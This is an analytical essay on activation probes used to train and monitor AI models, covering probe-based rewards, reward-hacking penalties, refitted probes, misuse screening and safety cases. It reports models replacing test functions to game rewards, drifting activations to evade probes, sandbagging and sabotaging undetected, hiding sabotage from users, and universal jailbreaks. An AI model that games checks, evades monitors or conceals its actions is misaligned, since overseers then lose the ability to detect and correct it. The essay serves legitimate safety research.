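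One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. Those scores are the reward for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

The reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text. The model in training could therefore increase its reward only by changing what it wrote. It might still have found text that misled the probes, so the reward also included ratings of whether the text was legible and on topic.

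The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, mostly through monitoring and correction. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 points came from placing corrections in the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without this training, the same monitoring and correction process reduced false claims by roughly 31%.

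Prasad and colleagues estimate that probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with $344,000 for Gemini with web search, the method the probes replaced. The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer and the original averaged 63.6, so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims.

The reward probes also seem to have kept working after the training. When Prasad and colleagues used them to pick the best of 32 attempted corrections, the probes did about as well with the trained model's activations as with the original's. If they worked only with the original's, a developer would have to run both models. However, the comparison covers one training run, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training might make evasion easier than learning the intended behaviour.

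### Penalties during reinforcement learning

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports the least reassuring results. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to solve programming problems, but it could also get full marks by replacing the function that tested its code. A probe scored the activations of the model being trained, and each flagged answer lost points.

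In early experiments, the researchers tried logistic-regression probes that averaged over all tokens or used only the last one. The probes' scores depended heavily on answer length, and the probes missed more as answers grew longer during training. The researchers give no figures for these failures. For the averaging probes, the problem resembles the dilution that made Gemini probes miss attacks in long prompts. Switching to an attention-based design from Kramár and colleagues made the scores less sensitive to length.

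Even with the new design, most runs with a simple penalty ended in reward hacking. A rough calculation shows why. Passing the tests earned 3 points and compiling earned 0.5, so a successful hack earned 3.5 before any penalty. When hacking began to rise sharply, the model could solve about 35% of the problems, so an honest attempt earned an average of 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55 points.

On separate test examples, the probe caught 51% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the other answers. With a penalty of 3 points, the average rewards would be

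$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 0.51 \times 3 = 1.97 \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 1.55 - 0.096 \times 3 = 1.26$$

Hacking therefore earned more reward even without any change in how the model represented it. Wong and colleagues give rewards of 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt under a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time and makes its errors at random. A model also can't learn to exploit random errors. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well against hacking as real monitors of similar accuracy.

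To find out how the model got past the probe, the researchers ran the same answers through the trained model and the original one and compared the scores:

$$\text{drift} = s_{\text{trained}}(x) - s_{\text{original}}(x)$$

If the probe gives an answer a low score on both the original and the trained model, the text falls into one of the probe's existing blind spots. If the score is low only on the trained model, training has changed how the model represents the text. Answers that fell into blind spots appeared first. The change in representation began only after hacking had become common, and it reached an average of −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe affected the model only through its reward, so a model can learn to shift its activations even when training doesn't adjust them directly through the probe.

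Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also produced more drift. An alternative is screening, which drops flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. Screening with a probe caused no drift, but hacking still spread in forms the probe missed. Even when screening removed every true hack, models still learned to hack in four of ten runs. The remaining training data included failed attempts at hacking and correct answers that also replaced the test function, and nothing discouraged either.

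The researchers then combined screening, a lower threshold and easier training problems on two other tasks. In medical conversations, where the hack was to agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, the probe reduced hacking by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitoring and lowered performance by 1.2 points. In biographies, where the hack was to invent details, the probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. It caught only about 30% of the invented details that appeared during training.

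### What a refitted probe can establish

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fitted new linear probes after training and tested them on 250 harmful and 250 benign held-out exchanges. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

| Probe used in training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 |
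| One linear probe, updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sixteen non-linear probes, frozen | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Sixteen non-linear probes, updated | 0.85 | 0.87 |

For dishonesty in Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.99 before training and 0.98 to 0.99 afterwards. With 250 examples of each class, an AUROC near 0.88 has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the changes are too small to interpret. The results held up fairly well on other datasets, including some that the researchers had not used for training or evaluation.

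These results show that the activations in this experiment still differed between harmful and benign text after training, so a developer with labelled examples could build a working monitor for any of the trained models. The worst outcome would have been for training to erase that difference.

A refitted probe's AUROC doesn't show whether the model behaves well or whether an existing monitor still works. Refitted probes have the same AUROC of 0.90 on the Llama models trained against frozen and updated linear probes, although only training against updated probes had largely stopped the harmful answers. In the frozen runs, the old probe passed harmful answers that a new one could have detected, and a developer who didn't refit it would have seen only reassuringly low scores.

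In the main test, the trained model processed exchanges from an existing dataset instead of writing its own, and the exchanges were the same before and after training. If the dataset's harmful texts contain distinctive words, a probe could keep a high AUROC by relying on those words, even if the model's representation of harm had changed.

When the Llama model answered the bomb request with a harmless recipe, a refitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. It could equally be a false alarm, like those that alarming words caused in other harmfulness probes. A classifier trained on word counts from the same exchanges would help distinguish these two explanations.

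More fundamentally, refitting requires labelled examples of the behaviour. These are easy to get for toxic replies and replaced test functions but not for well-hidden lies, which is already a problem when testing deception probes. In the honesty experiment, refitted probes had an AUROC of only 0.69 to 0.72 on MASK, the benchmark used to measure the improvement. The original model's probe scored only 0.73, so this weakness came from moving to a new dataset rather than from the training.

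The angle between old and new probes is also hard to interpret. The updated probes turned by up to about 90 degrees, much further than the safety direction turned in the successor models that Tsatsos tested. But the ten probes that Wehner and Fritz trained on different samples from the same unchanged model had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, or an angle of about 76 degrees. Two probes can point in very different directions and both work, so a large angle doesn't prove that the model's representation has turned.

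Wong and colleagues' comparison with the original model tests whether training has lowered a probe's score for identical text. It requires a stored copy of the original model but no labels. The drift in scores was mostly confined to the layer that the probe monitored and one nearby, so probes at other layers might reveal it. However, a score can drift without the model misbehaving. In one run, the model never learned to hack, but a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of its answers at first, and the drift that followed removed false alarms.

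### Should anyone train on a model's internals?

In March 2025, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the concern is that a model may learn to evade the tools people use to audit it without behaving any better. In February 2026, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that researching how to use a model's internals in training is reasonable, because the benefits of doing so and the risks to interpretability tools both need testing.

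Frozen probes behaved as Mowshowitz's warning predicts. The penalty went to zero, but the harmful answers continued and the probe stopped detecting them. In reinforcement learning, probes lost accuracy even though they affected the model only through its reward. *Neural Chameleons* (December 2025) found that a model can be trained so that it also evades monitors that weren't used in its training. The four studies above didn't set out to produce such a model, but keeping a probe out of training clearly doesn't guarantee that it will still work.

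However, training against a probe does not always defeat monitoring. Training against updated probes made models less harmful and more honest, and new probes could still detect both properties. In *Features as Rewards*, the probes used as rewards still worked after training.

The same evidence supports Nanda's case for research, because it shows how much the outcome depends on details. A probe that fails when frozen can succeed when researchers update it, and screening avoids the drift that a penalty causes. Developers couldn't have learned this without running the experiments. Nanda also worked on the reinforcement learning study, which provides some of the strongest evidence against using probes carelessly.

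The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because allowing research on a technique doesn't mean allowing its use on a model that people depend on. The favourable results come from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, as few as 30 steps in the honesty experiment. It is unknown whether updated probes would keep working under much longer training, as the researchers acknowledge.

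Wrongly relying on probe training is also a worse mistake than wrongly avoiding it, which only rules out one of several ways to improve a model. A developer who relies on it may lose a monitor without noticing, since a model will score low whether it has stopped misbehaving or learned to evade the probe. Anyone who trains against probes therefore needs another way to distinguish these cases, such as independent checks of the model's behaviour and a stored copy of the original model for comparison.

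## What do developers use activation monitors for, and should they rely on them?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all described activation monitors that screen conversations for misuse. A developer could also use such a monitor to check a new model for deception before release, or to watch a deployed model that may have an incentive to hide information. Each use requires different evidence that the monitor is reliable, so a failure in one use may be only weak evidence about another.

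### Screening for misuse

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed Google's deployment of probes against cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini. The deployed probes may differ from the ones they tested, so the error rates they report are only a guide to those of the deployed probes. Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as production-grade, but they measured its refusal rate on real traffic without letting it block anything.

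OpenAI introduced activation classifiers in July 2026 for Sol and Terra, two of its three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two roles for them. In higher-risk uses, a classifier monitors the activations while the model writes. If it detects signs that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending the reply to the user until a separate check is complete. In all conversations, activation classifiers also help identify messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, which the system passes to a safety reasoner, a language model trained to apply OpenAI's rules.

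This second role avoids a weakness of the Google and Anthropic cascades, where a text that scores low enough on the probe never reaches the second detector. OpenAI also runs an older kind of topic classifier at this stage, and a flag from any classifier sends the message on.

OpenAI trains and tunes the activation classifiers separately for each model, because activation patterns differ between models. This precaution is sensible because the false-positive rate of one of Shire and Kim's frozen probes rose fifteenfold after a model update. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, also has activation classifiers. OpenAI combines them with training the model to refuse harmful requests, reviewing suspicious accounts, and reserving the most sensitive help for vetted users.

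OpenAI has published the recall of GPT-5.6's whole monitoring system on deliberately difficult cases:

| Subject | Prompts | Replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

These figures don't show how much the activation classifiers contribute, and OpenAI gives no false-positive rate with them. The prompt check misses 25.1% of the cybersecurity cases. If "overall" means that the system flagged the prompt, the reply or both, then 19.4% get past both checks, so the reply check catches less than a quarter of what the prompt check misses. In biology, it catches more than half.

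OpenAI worries less about single misses because serious misuse takes many steps, and an attacker has to get each one past the safeguards. Suppose a project takes five steps and the system has a 19.4% chance of missing each one. The chance that all five get through is about 0.03% if the misses are independent, but still 19.4% if they always coincide because a trick that works on one step works on all of them.

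The argument therefore depends on whether attackers can find a universal jailbreak. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours, and these seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. Its testers could see the classifiers' labels, which real attackers can't, and OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported. But AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. In later tests of Astra, four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

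### Checking a model before release

Anthropic seems to have used activations in this way for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on the system card, describes an automated search through transcripts from the model's training. The search flagged transcripts in which internal features reached the 99th percentile of activation and found episodes of manipulation and bypassing security.

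A search like this can't establish that a model is honest. If Anthropic calculated the percentile from the same transcripts, each feature would flag about 1% of them however the model behaved. The search is useful for giving investigators a shortlist. They can tolerate many false alarms because they can read the flagged transcripts before drawing conclusions.

Some features may also respond mainly to particular words. One, labelled as guilt and shame over wrongdoing, was active on words like "dishonest" when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them, so a keyword search might have found the same passage.

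Another third-party summary, *Claude Mythos alignment welfare system card* (2026), reports that features associated with concealment and manipulation were active when earlier versions of the model hid what they had done. The investigators apparently examined episodes they already knew about. This supports the view that the model was concealing something, but it doesn't show how many unknown episodes monitoring those features would reveal.

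### Watching a model that may have something to hide

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model as separate risks. OpenAI uses activations to help screen what people ask of Astra, but the monitor it describes for unauthorised actions works from text. That monitor checks the model's written reasoning and actions, together with the text going in and out of the conversation.

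An activation monitor that screens users well may not also catch harmful actions by the model itself. Developers can collect examples of harmful requests, and a model has no obvious reason to disguise how it processes them. But a model that is concealing harmful behavior might act differently when it detects signs of monitoring. All copies of the model also share the same weights, so if the monitor misses harmful behavior in one copy, it will probably miss it in the others. And one missed action might be enough for a model to do serious damage, whereas OpenAI's argument about misuse assumes that an attacker needs many.

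The failures of deception probes are also weak evidence against misuse probes. Kumar's probe lost most of its accuracy when a model lied in a pirate's voice, but that doesn't mean Google's probes would miss a request for malware written in the same style. Other faults affect both kinds of probe because they come from how the monitors work. Averaging over a long text dilutes any short signal, and a change to the model can shift the scores of any frozen probe.

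### The case for relying more on internals

Developers may need activation monitors more as models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, becomes less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

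OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), gives three causes for the decline:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and tools, many of which OpenAI has to supervise in training. This blurs the line between those messages and the reasoning, which OpenAI tries not to supervise so that models have no incentive to hide anything in it.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
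- They can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning.

AISI has measured the last of these. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol could handle maths problems that take a person 3.6 minutes (its "time horizon"), compared with 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

New architectures could make the problem worse. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worry about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. They mainly fear that other companies will take the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Such a model would still have activations that developers could monitor.

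Pachocki sees great value in combining chain-of-thought and activation monitoring, and says OpenAI is working on it. The best objection is that one monitor's weakness doesn't show that another is strong. In Oldfield and colleagues' tests, a model's original activations added little to what a rerun could recover from the text. But those tests didn't cover reasoning that the model never wrote down, which is where activations would be most useful.

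Written reasoning is also still useful for monitoring. Astra's evasions mostly come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. AISI found that monitors with access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning were still effective, and much more reliable than those with access only to its actions. In one test, AISI placed Sol in situations where sabotage had already begun. Sol continued the sabotage in about 1% of trials, and in 76% of those it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but didn't disclose it to the user. A monitor with access only to the messages to the user could have missed every case in that 76%.

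OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* lists activations among the things a developer could give a monitor. Researchers could test whether activations help by running the same monitor on the same episodes with and without them, and counting how many more cases it catches with them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, puts more emphasis on keeping reasoning readable. Fortune reports that he urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for this. A standard could discourage opaque architectures, but it would do less about models that get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a LessWrong post, predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably no longer serve its current purpose.

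### The case against

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda describe a shortage of reliably labelled examples of strategic deception. This shortage is a strong objection to treating a probe's low score as evidence that a model is honest. The objection is much weaker against misuse monitors, because people can usually judge whether an answer helps with a cyberattack. It is also weaker when investigators use activations only to choose which transcripts to read.

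The other main objection, which applies to all three uses, is that a monitor is trained on past examples and future inputs may not resemble them. Kramár and colleagues call probes fragile when inputs differ from the training data, and acknowledge that their own methods don't fully solve this problem for jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations. They still recommend probes, preferably in a cascade with a language model, but a cascade misses any unfamiliar attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

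Defenders of activation monitors can reply that every alternative has the same weakness. Text classifiers and models trained to refuse also learn from past examples. Pachocki writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. This is a good reason to use several safeguards with different weaknesses, but it doesn't justify depending heavily on any one of them.

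OpenAI takes a similar view of monitoring in general. In *Path to Astra*, it says that its safeguards against unauthorised actions "cannot replace good alignment", and that it wants future models never to trigger them. But developers also need some way to find out whether a model is aligned, and Pachocki says that the ability to test alignment methods is, for now, arguably more important than the methods themselves. If so, developers can't treat monitoring as a minor backup, even though their monitors are unreliable.

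### What a safety case would have to claim

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Pachocki wants developers to build up such cases as models become more capable. He also wants mandatory safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He doesn't specify what a safety case should claim about a monitor, but the experiments so far suggest what it would need.

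For a misuse monitor, the main claim would be a limit on the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. If the model gives harmful answers to a share $c$ of these requests, and the monitor misses a share $m$ of those answers, the share that gets through is

$$c \times m$$

GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks OpenAI had designed to defeat earlier models, so $c$ would be 41%. If the monitor missed 19.4% of the answers, the overall cybersecurity figure above, 8% of the requests would succeed. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different tests.

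The real $m$ could also be higher, because a request that gets past the model's training may be harder for the monitor to catch. OpenAI trains its models' refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to make their errors less alike. A safety case would have to show that separate training achieves this, by measuring the monitor's misses on requests that the model answers. It would also have to state which model version, languages, text lengths and kinds of attacker the claim covers, and how soon the developer would retest the monitor after a change.

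For a deception check before release, the safety case would need to say how likely the check was to find a problem if there was one. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a probability $p$ that the model has a deceptive tendency, and the check would reveal that tendency with probability $r$. Ignoring false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}$$

If $p$ is 10% and $r$ is 60%, a clean result lowers the probability to 4.3%. If $r$ is only 10%, the probability falls to 9.1%, which is little reassurance. Estimating $r$ takes reliable examples of deception, so developers who cite a clean result in a safety case still have to solve the labelling problem.

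If a model may be hiding something, the developer would have to claim that the monitor still works when the model tries to evade it. OpenAI tested Astra's chain-of-thought monitors in this way and reported where they failed. An activation monitor would need a similar test, in which the model carries out harmful tasks while trying to keep the monitor's score below a fixed threshold. The neurofeedback studies didn't test this. The developer would also need evidence that training hadn't taught the model to lower that score. Comparing the model with a stored earlier version could help provide this evidence.

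The claim would also have to cover timing. A misuse monitor can hold back a reply until a second check has finished, but an agent may delete files or send data before anyone responds to a flag. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions runs alongside the agent, and the company warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.
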